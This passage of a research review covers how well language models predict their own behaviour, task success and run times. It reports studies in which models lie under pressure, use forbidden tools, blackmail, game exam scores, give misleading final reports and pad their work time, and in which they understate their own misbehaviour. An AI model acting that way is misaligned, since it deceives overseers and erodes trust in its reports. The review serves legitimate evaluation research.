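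*Would this change your answer?* is the closest to a repeat of Binder's comparison between a model and an outsider with the same training, although it uses a different question. The model sees a conversation it took part in and has to say whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. In one case, a model called Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two names in the code were "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. The wrong options were also plausible, because the researchers' investigating agent had selected them as worth trying.

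The self-trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B models showed no sign of privileged access on this task. This need not contradict the earlier result. Both models are much smaller than Llama 70B and may lack the capacity to simulate a reply and examine it in one go. Self-simulation is also harder on this task, because the model has to work out how often it would behave in some way under the new prompt and compare that with the old one. An outsider can also read the conversation, which contains most of the clues. Repeating Binder's original questions on large current models, with closely related models as the outsiders, would be more informative than any of these studies.

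### From one prompt to a general tendency

Forecasting a model's answer to a single prompt is usually unnecessary, because anyone who can ask the model whether its next number would be odd can send it the sequence and check. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to help models ignore biasing details in a prompt. The models mostly failed to say what they would have decided if the prompt had been different, so the researchers let each model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the actual decision.

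Forecasts of general tendencies would be more useful than forecasts of single replies, because measuring a tendency takes many runs. But a model can predict single replies well and still forecast a tendency very poorly. Suppose a model predicts that it will stick to its answer in each of 100 disputes with a user, and it gives in 20 times. It is right about 80% of the disputes, but its forecasts imply that it gives in 0% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. Its mistakes are all in the same direction, so asking about more disputes would not average them out.

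Llama 3.3 70B led both forecasting tasks in Introspect-Bench, and it is also the model that predicted it would never give in to a user in any of 34 subjects. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results make it hard to treat accuracy in predicting the next few words as a sign of general self-knowledge.

Showing a model the exact situations improves its forecasts only a little. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models an abstract description of a set of situations, the average correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.04. When the models could read the actual questions, it rose to 0.24, typically a little over a quarter of the noise ceiling. In the single-exchange tests, the questions contained everything that defined the situation, so the models had the information they needed to simulate their replies one by one. Either they did not, or they could not combine the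 results into a rate.

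## Predicting tendencies across many situations

When models could read the exact questions, Blandfort and Pawar asked them about one question at a time, up to 20 for each set of situations, and averaged the answers themselves. The forecasts were still weak even though the models did not have to combine their answers into a rate, so mistakes in that step cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why a rate is harder than a reply

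A model that gets only a description of a situation also lacks a specific case to simulate. If it is told that a user will dispute its correct answer to a chemistry question, it has no particular dispute to work from. When it reads an actual prompt, its activations contain some information about its upcoming reply, but not about how often it would give in across hundreds of prompts. The weights determine that rate only in the way that the rules of a card game determine how often the dealer wins, so finding it takes many trials or a calculation.

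Blandfort and Pawar proposed this account as a hypothesis, partly to explain a fine-tuning experiment, and did not test it by looking inside a model. Some rates also depend on much more than the next reply. For example, whether an airline agent breaks company policy may depend on what a customer says twenty steps into the conversation.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

The researchers measured nine kinds of behaviour in twelve systems. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The table shows how well three kinds of forecast correlated with the measured rates, averaged over the systems.

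| Behaviour counted | Self-forecast from a description | Self-forecast from the exact questions | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Giving up a correct answer when a user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong exam answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
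| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure (agent) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Breaking airline policy (agent) | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human (agent) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die (agent) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so other models' scores predict a model's own scores very well, leaving little for self-knowledge to add. Other models' behaviour did not help predict breaches of airline policy, so self-knowledge would be most valuable there, but the self-forecasts reached only 0.11. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the test had just seven conditions and the forecaster saw only how each task began.

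### Where Llama gives in

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user. When the researchers asked about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you", Llama again answered 0%, so neither forecast could help someone find the subjects in which it gives in most.

Reading the exact questions raised the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour from zero to 0.20. The cross-model mean, which takes no input from Llama, reached 0.37. Someone who had never used Llama but had watched other models argue with users could have ranked its weak subjects somewhat better than Llama did. The difference between 0.20 and 0.37 could be chance, because the test covered a few dozen subjects at most, with at most 20 arguments in each. Llama is also harder to predict than most of the twelve systems. Their averages on this test were 0.37 for self-forecasts and 0.67 for the cross-model mean.

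To see whether Llama would stop always answering 0, the researchers rewrote the question in bureaucratic, informal and slang styles, and in some versions added that models give in all the time. Llama either kept answering 0 or reported giving in at rates that were almost unrelated to the subject. Some other models gave answers that varied by subject, but they rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. A developer who had measured some of such a model's behaviour could reverse its forecasts and learn something from them.

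### Fifteen ways of forecasting

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen methods, which differ in what information the forecaster gets and who the question is about. The averages below cover all nine behaviours, except in the few cases where a method did not apply to a behaviour.

| Information | How the forecast was made | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model forecasts its own rate | 0.04 |
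| | The model forecasts the rate for AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| | The model says which of two values it would put first | 0.09 |
| | The model picks which of two situations is likelier to make it act | 0.22 |
| | Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model forecasts its own rate | 0.19 |
| | Another model forecasts it from the same examples | 0.28 |
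| | Another model forecasts it from a written summary | 0.30 |
| The exact questions | The model forecasts its own rate | 0.24 |
| | The model forecasts the rate for AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | The model picks the likelier of two situations | 0.22 |
| | Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| Newly written, similar situations | Researchers measure the model in them | 0.14 |
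| | The same, with the exact questions as a guide to writing them | 0.11 |
| Other models' measured rates | Cross-model mean | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but the improvement did not depend on the model reading about itself. A model given its own record forecast its behaviour less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, given the same record. Because Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be a better forecaster, the researchers also had six models read one another's records. Forecasts from a model's own record correlated 0.24 with its behaviour, and forecasts from other models' records correlated 0.25 with those models' behaviour.

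Asking models about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well as asking them about "you". With the exact questions, the self-forecast was 0.03 worse (95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better). Models could have answered the general question by simulating themselves, but removing every "you" from the instructions barely changed the results. In situations where a model misbehaved more than other models did, it also did not raise its forecast for itself relative to its forecast for agents in general.

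Other models' forecasts about themselves did even better, at 0.35, though averaging may explain some of that advantage. When the researchers paired the models one to one, a model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's, a self-advantage of 0.02. On the data the researchers used to choose their prompts, the self-advantage had seemed to come mainly from exam accuracy and forbidden tools. They predicted in writing that the final test would show the same pattern, but it didn't. Three of their thirteen written predictions failed, including this one.

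One result suggests that the forecasts reflect more than shared knowledge. After adjustment for the cross-model mean, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from forecasts of demographic bias and giving in to users. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or a shared reaction to the questions that the mean did not capture. For forecasts based on a description, the remaining correlation was only 0.04, which is consistent with zero.

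Measuring a model's behaviour in similar situations was a surprisingly poor way to predict its tendencies. It beat every other method on blackmail and the other extreme scenarios, with a correlation of 0.56, but was close to useless on several of the rest. The new situations often failed to recreate the pressure that made the model misbehave. When the scenario writer saw the original blackmail prompts, it copied their email inbox format, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Behavioural tests therefore do not necessarily predict better than asking the model, even though asking gave weak results.

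### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself changed the level of its forecasts more than their accuracy. On the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19 points). Showing models the exact questions reduced this gap to 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they forecast rates 7 points higher for themselves, so they were not just giving themselves lower numbers. People also predict more good deeds from themselves than from others.

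| Behaviour | Forecast minus measured rate, asked about "you" (points) | Asked about AI agents in general (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Picking a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

The more flattering forecast is sometimes the more accurate one. When asked how often they would pick a wrong answer for points, models were almost right, but their forecasts for AI agents in general were much too high. For forbidden tools, forecasts were much too low whether the question was about "you" or about AI agents in general. The general question removes most of the average understatement, but its errors are about as large, with a mean absolute error across all nine behaviours of 27 points, compared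 with 25 for the question about "you".

Models also seem to answer the two questions differently, tending to state a policy when asked "Would you?" and to give an estimate when asked about AI agents in general. In a test of wordings with six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. Asked the general question, one model reasoned that a typical assistant gives heavy weight to a confident user, and put the chance of switching at 100%. Describing the behaviour more exactly could make the denial worse. A small Gemini model had predicted that it would pick the higher-scoring exam option 75% of the time, but its forecast fell to 0 once the instructions made clear that this option was wrong.

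Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models had good forecasts of their behaviour but withheld them. They used a survey technique for sensitive questions, in which respondents give only the number of acts on a list that they would commit. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive act gives an estimated rate for that act, without any respondent admitting to it. The correlation between these estimates and the models' actual behaviour was 0.00. This counts against the idea that the models were withholding good forecasts, though a model could misreport the count as well.

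The researchers decided to compare the size of the shift after seeing the final results, so this comparison deserves less confidence than one planned beforehand. But they had already predicted that self-forecasts would not overstate any of the behaviours on average, and the results matched this prediction.

### Do larger models know themselves better?

On the four tests that suited both groups, the correlation between self-forecasts and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). An improvement of 0.17 would matter a good deal when the starting correlation is near zero, so the study does not rule out an effect of scale. Across all twelve systems, those that did better on exam questions also tended to forecast their own behaviour better (r = 0.48), but with so few systems this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

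When given the exact questions, larger models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. Here too, the gain does not seem to come from self-knowledge, since the larger models forecast smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, and letting them reason also improved their forecasts for AI agents in general.

Several large models never broke the rules in some of the agent tests, which left nothing to rank. They may be safer, or they may have recognised the tests, and the study provides no way to determine which. All nine evaluations are public, so models may also have read about them in training. That should make forecasting easier, which strengthens the negative result for these behaviours but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

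### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, what their choices imply. A stated preference becomes a forecast when it implies a particular choice. A model's stated preference for honesty over kindness, for example, predicts that it will tell an unwelcome truth when the two conflict.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions about principles, each in ten wordings, and then gave them concrete scenarios. A model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1, for instance, agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians,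 but not into two people.

That is hardly a contradiction, since the principle was about sacrificing one person. The researchers varied the scenarios to find the point at which a model's choice would change, so the average deviation depends on how far they went. Some of the general questions were about people rather than the model, such as whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The results show that a general principle is a poor guide to choices in particular cases, but not that the models misdescribed themselves by as much as the average deviation.

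The third model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused to take sides on 84% of the general questions, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how such neutral answers affect the result. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They then built a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two.

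When models had to pick a side in both the abstract pairs and the dilemmas, the correlations between the two varied widely. Most of the correlations rose when the researchers allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract pairs and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing a model to choose between values it has no firm view on adds noise, and allowing neutral answers removes it. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models stopped choosing, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The choice of answer options can therefore produce a gap of almost any size between a model's abstract preferences and its choices in dilemmas. The forced dilemma is probably the more realistic test for an agent that has to act, although an agent can sometimes decline to act.

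When only the abstract pairs allowed neutral answers, more capable models also had rankings that matched more closely. This doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar, because a capable model may have a better grasp of the values that AI assistants share. Models did not reliably follow their stated rankings even when Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas, and for many models the match got worse.

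Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison. Suppose a model considers a missed illness $k$ times as bad as a false alarm. If it can only diagnose the illness or rule it out, it should diagnose whenever the probability $p$ of illness satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A model that gives $k$ as 4 should diagnose at 20% or above. If it waits until 50%, its decisions imply a $k$ of 1. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied a fuller version of this method to four diagnostic tasks. In this version, the model can also defer the decision. All the models tested, including GPT-5, had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained their own decisions.

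The models did better at reporting probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the same group asked models for the probability that a patient was ill in one conversation and for a decision in another. If the stated probability includes all the information the model uses to decide, knowing the decision too should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. It did improve them, but only slightly for the strongest models. A model may therefore be able to report how likely something is while giving a poor account of how much weight it puts on being wrong.

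### When preferences do predict behaviour

The best evidence that stated preferences can predict behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to choose between pairs of entities from a set of 72. The rankings derived from these choices agreed closely with the models' direct rankings of the entities (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

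In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The models tended to recommend the ones they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when asked about entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, and they could not see their earlier answers. All these correlations are higher than the average for self-forecasts on any of Blandfort and Pawar's nine behaviours.

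Preferences predicted the quality of the models' work much less well. The researchers told models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for an entity. Two models scored slightly higher when they preferred that entity, one scored slightly lower, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect of preference in longer agent tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect more directly. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told the models in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular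 outcome if the work won a competition. Judges compared the work without seeing this promise.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

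The models could evidently do better work, and the judges could see the difference, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't lead the models to do it. The 95% interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small. The results for harmful causes show that what happens to the prize can affect the work. However, the researchers chose those causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, not because of any model's own ranking. They also did not test the most capable models of the time.

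### Why the studies disagree

The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Slama and colleagues found that a model's preference ranking was strongly linked to its recommendations but only weakly, if at all, to its performance, and Zhou and Ackerman found roughly the same. The ranking comes from choices and predicts other choices, but it is not a forecast of how hard a model works.

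How closely the question resembles the behaviour also matters. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are almost the same question, and the donation prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the models to apply their own preferences. The refusals are more impressive because no one had asked the models about refusing. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the forecast resembles the behaviour much less, since a sentence about disputes with users has to predict the model's conduct in hundreds of them.

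A language model's choices in one situation may not predict its choices in another when several motives compete. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used 15 standard tests to measure models' concern for themselves, others, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict how the models played three games that set these concerns against one another. However, a statistical model fitted to play in one of the games was somewhat useful for predicting play in the others.

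Predicting that it will lie or use a forbidden tool also reflects badly on a model, whereas preferring one charity to another does not. Asking the model to compare two options helps as well, perhaps because it doesn't have to estimate how often it would misbehave. When Blandfort and Pawar asked which of two situations was more likely to make the model act, instead of asking for a rate, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22.

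The studies differ most in what they count as success. Slama and colleagues asked whether a model's preferences predict its own advice. Blandfort and Pawar object that studies of this kind lack a baseline that leaves the model out. If all five models like the same charities, any one of them could predict the others' advice. A correlation of 0.98 would then show that a model's preferences are consistent, but not that it knows anything particular to itself. Swapping the preference lists between models would show how much of the match is specific to each model. A user who only wants to know which charity the chatbot will recommend can rely on its stated preference either way.

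## Predicting success and duration on a task

When asked to predict whether they will complete a task, most models greatly overestimate their chances of success. They also misjudge how long their work will take. The newest agents usually overestimate the time they need, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Early work on these forecasts used trivia questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already written is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, before writing anything, that it will answer a question correctly, so only P(IK) is a self-forecast.

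The researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. They had a model answer each question 30 times, and if 20 answers were right, they trained it to predict about 67% for that question. An extra output attached to the model computed this forecast from its activations, so the model did not state it in words.

The largest model had 52 billion weights. The table shows how well its forecasts separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

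| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the probabilities were badly calibrated and mostly too low. The forecasts did respond sensibly to new information. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt.

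A model could get a good AUROC just by recognising hard questions. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different text and compared their forecasts on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average forecast of its own success was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The forecasts therefore contained a little information specific to each model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared pairs of newer models and found that almost all of their calibration was shared, including when they gave their confidence before the task.

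Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". An agent's success depends on a long series of file edits, commands and test results that have not happened yet, so the forecast must cover much more than a single answer.

### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off reasoning because a model that reasoned first might solve the whole problem before forecasting. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

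Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

The researchers then tested the forecasts in a game. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and could see its earlier contracts and their results. If it accepted a contract, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

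All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. By the fifth contract, however, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing.

Sonnet 3.5 had not become any better at telling risky contracts from safe ones. It had a modest ability to do so from the start, but a model that accepts every contract gets no benefit from knowing which ones are risky. Sonnet began to benefit when it started declining the contracts it rated lowest.

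#### Reasonable decisions from inflated probabilities

If a model estimates its chance of success at $p$, its expected profit from a contract is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ dollars. At an estimate of 80%, that is 60 cents, so accepting looks like a good decision. If the true chance is 50%, the expected profit is actually zero.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed from their stated probabilities in this way. For each level of profit so far, $w$, they looked for a threshold $p_T$ above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. At the threshold itself, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

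$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Here $u(w)$ is the value the model places on a profit of $w$. Solving the equation step by step gave a value function for each model, and all of these functions increased with profit. The models were also risk-averse, meaning that they accepted only when the odds were better than even. Their decisions were therefore roughly those of a cautious agent trying to make money, and they lost out because their probability estimates were too high.

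"Rational" here means only that the models' decisions were consistent with the probabilities they stated. The models wrote each probability just before the decision in the same reply, so it may have influenced the decision. The test doesn't cover how they set those probabilities, and a rational agent that kept losing contracts would have lowered them much further.

The game also did not require much self-knowledge. It used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could have played perfectly by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

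### Forecasts while the work is under way

An agent might forecast better once it has seen the code. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents could make up to 70 tool calls per issue, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve, but most did not. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Sonnet's discrimination, its ability to tell the issues it would solve from those it would not, rose at first because its confidence climbed quickly on the issues it would solve. Discrimination then fell below its starting level as confidence slowly climbed on the failures too. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

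Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. They had a second copy of the agent's model read the record of the agent's work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and estimate the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its actual success rate was 27%. The halfway estimate was fairly close on average, but it was of little use for stopping failing runs early, because confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones.

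The studies' different set-ups may explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Barkan's agents judged their own work as they did it. In Kaddour's study, a second copy of the model read an unfinished record of the agent's work and was told to consider whether the agent seemed confused. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

Any forecast made before the work starts is also limited, because two attempts at the same task look identical until the agent has done something. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small Qwen agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence separated easier chores from harder ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. But at the outset, it was no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same chore.

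### Forecasts before and reviews after

Kaddour and colleagues also asked copies of the model for estimates before the agent started and after it had finished. Beforehand, a copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, a copy read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant of this review, they told the copy to look for bugs first.

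| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Review of the patch | Review after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Only the estimates made before the work are full self-forecasts. A model reviewing its finished patch is judging code that already works or doesn't, as it might judge code written by someone else. A model could be good at reviewing and bad at forecasting, or the other way round.

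The forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the plain reviews did, although the forecasters had less information. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 for forecasts made before the work and 0.58 for reviews made after it, and Claude's was 0.64 and 0.55. These estimates are very uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% interval for Claude's forecasts runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so they might be quite good or no better than guessing. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank some attempts as likelier to succeed than others.

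If forecasts really are better than reviews, the reason may be that a plausible-looking patch misleads the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated beforehand that it had a 45% chance of success on a task in the qutebrowser web browser, noting that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs brought every model's average estimate closer to the truth. But GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it became less confident without getting better at spotting failures. A statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave far better calibration. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This would be a real improvement if it held up in a larger sample, but neither model's difference between good and bad patches was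 statistically significant. The researchers tried this only on reviews, so it's unclear whether asking "what could go wrong?" would improve a forecast.

Agents can also misreport what they have already done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that coding agents did not read all the files they were asked to review in 67.9% of runs, and that 80.4% of those runs ended with a misleading final response. These results are not evidence about the agents' ability to predict, because each agent's own record already showed which files it had read.

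Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, at predicting sports and awards results, and at a picture-guessing game. When asked afterwards how they had done, only the people seemed to lower their estimates.

### Has overconfidence shrunk?

Results from late 2026 range from mild overconfidence to some of the most severe on record. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their probability of success on two sets of command-line tasks, based on a description of each task. The estimates from GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, were 13 percentage points too high on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Those from two much smaller models were 22 to 41 points too high.

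GLM-5.2's advantage may come more from being good at the tasks than from forecasting well. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen in none. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than it would have got by forecasting its average success rate of 73% for every task.

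Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model estimated its chance of solving each one, then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or that had faulty statements. Of the other 87, the model solved 9, or 10%. Its average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions.

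The way the problems were chosen probably exaggerates the gap. A forecaster whose forecasts are too high as often as they are too low will still look overconfident if only its most optimistic forecasts are kept. The request for 100 such problems may also have led the model to rate some of them at 50% just to fill the list. But these effects can't easily explain an error of more than 50 points, especially since the model estimated its chances for one or two sessions and was given much more time.

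The model ranked the problems by difficulty better than it estimated its chances of solving them, with an AUROC of 0.71 for the ranking. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide which problems to try first. However, the AUROC is based on nine successes, which were not all independent, because one argument solved two problems and another solved three.

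*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) has a more encouraging result for GPT-5.5, which judged the feasibility of command-line tasks with an AUROC of about 0.89. Its expected calibration error was 0.19 on a set of 46 reports. Judging whether a task is feasible is slightly different from predicting whether this agent will complete it, and probably easier.

These gaps don't form a trend, because they depend heavily on task difficulty. A model that gives every task an 85% chance is 12 points too high if it succeeds 73% of the time, and 63 points too high if it succeeds 22% of the time. As agents improve, they will therefore look less overconfident on any fixed set of tasks, even if their forecasts never change. The best sign of real progress is still the trend among the Claude models in Barkan's first experiment, where discrimination improved as well. A fair test of newer models would match task difficulty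 to each model's ability. The late-2026 results show that a very capable model can still be far too confident on problems near the limit of its ability.

### How long a task will take

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a memory leak, and then timed them.

| Model | Median of estimate divided by actual time | Correlation of estimates with actual times |
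|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long. The two small open models typically gave estimates that were too short, but their estimates had no clear relation to the times they took, so they were hardly better than GPT-5 at predicting their own speed.

A model's running time depends on factors it has no direct access to, such as the hardware it runs on. In Garikaparthi's example, the same 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 seconds on a home computer and 8 seconds over the internet. If OLMo3-7B had run on a machine twice as fast, its median estimate would have gone from about half the actual time to slightly more than it, with no change in the model. GPT-5's ratio of estimated to actual time improved from 7.8 to 3.8 when Garikaparthi raised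 its reasoning effort from minimal to high, largely because the replies took longer.

A model can order tasks by duration without knowing the hardware. The models ordered randomly chosen pairs almost perfectly, so Garikaparthi picked 26 pairs designed to be difficult. In 11 of them, the task that sounded harder was generally the quicker one. For instance, a logic puzzle took slightly longer than a supposedly harder piece of code. GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 right, which suggests that it was judging by how hard a task sounded. That rule evidently works well for most pairs, but it would do badly on pairs selected to make it fail. Many of the differences in duration were also under a second or two.

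Newer agents forecast their running times more accurately. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had three of them forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, including programming, web research and office work, and then timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median actual time (minutes) | Forecasts that were too long | Average overestimate |
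|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66% | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83% | 3 times |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents distinguished short jobs from long ones. But even Fable 5.1's individual forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.6.

People usually underestimate instead, like the thesis students who took three weeks longer than they had predicted. Models may overestimate because they learn from human writing how long jobs take people, but do the jobs much faster. The agents seem to make some allowance for this difference in speed. In a preliminary test, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long, which understated how much faster it was.

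Keeping to a schedule is a separate skill from forecasting how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, it typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. It could check a clock as it worked, and in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep to fill the time.

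### Tokens and cost

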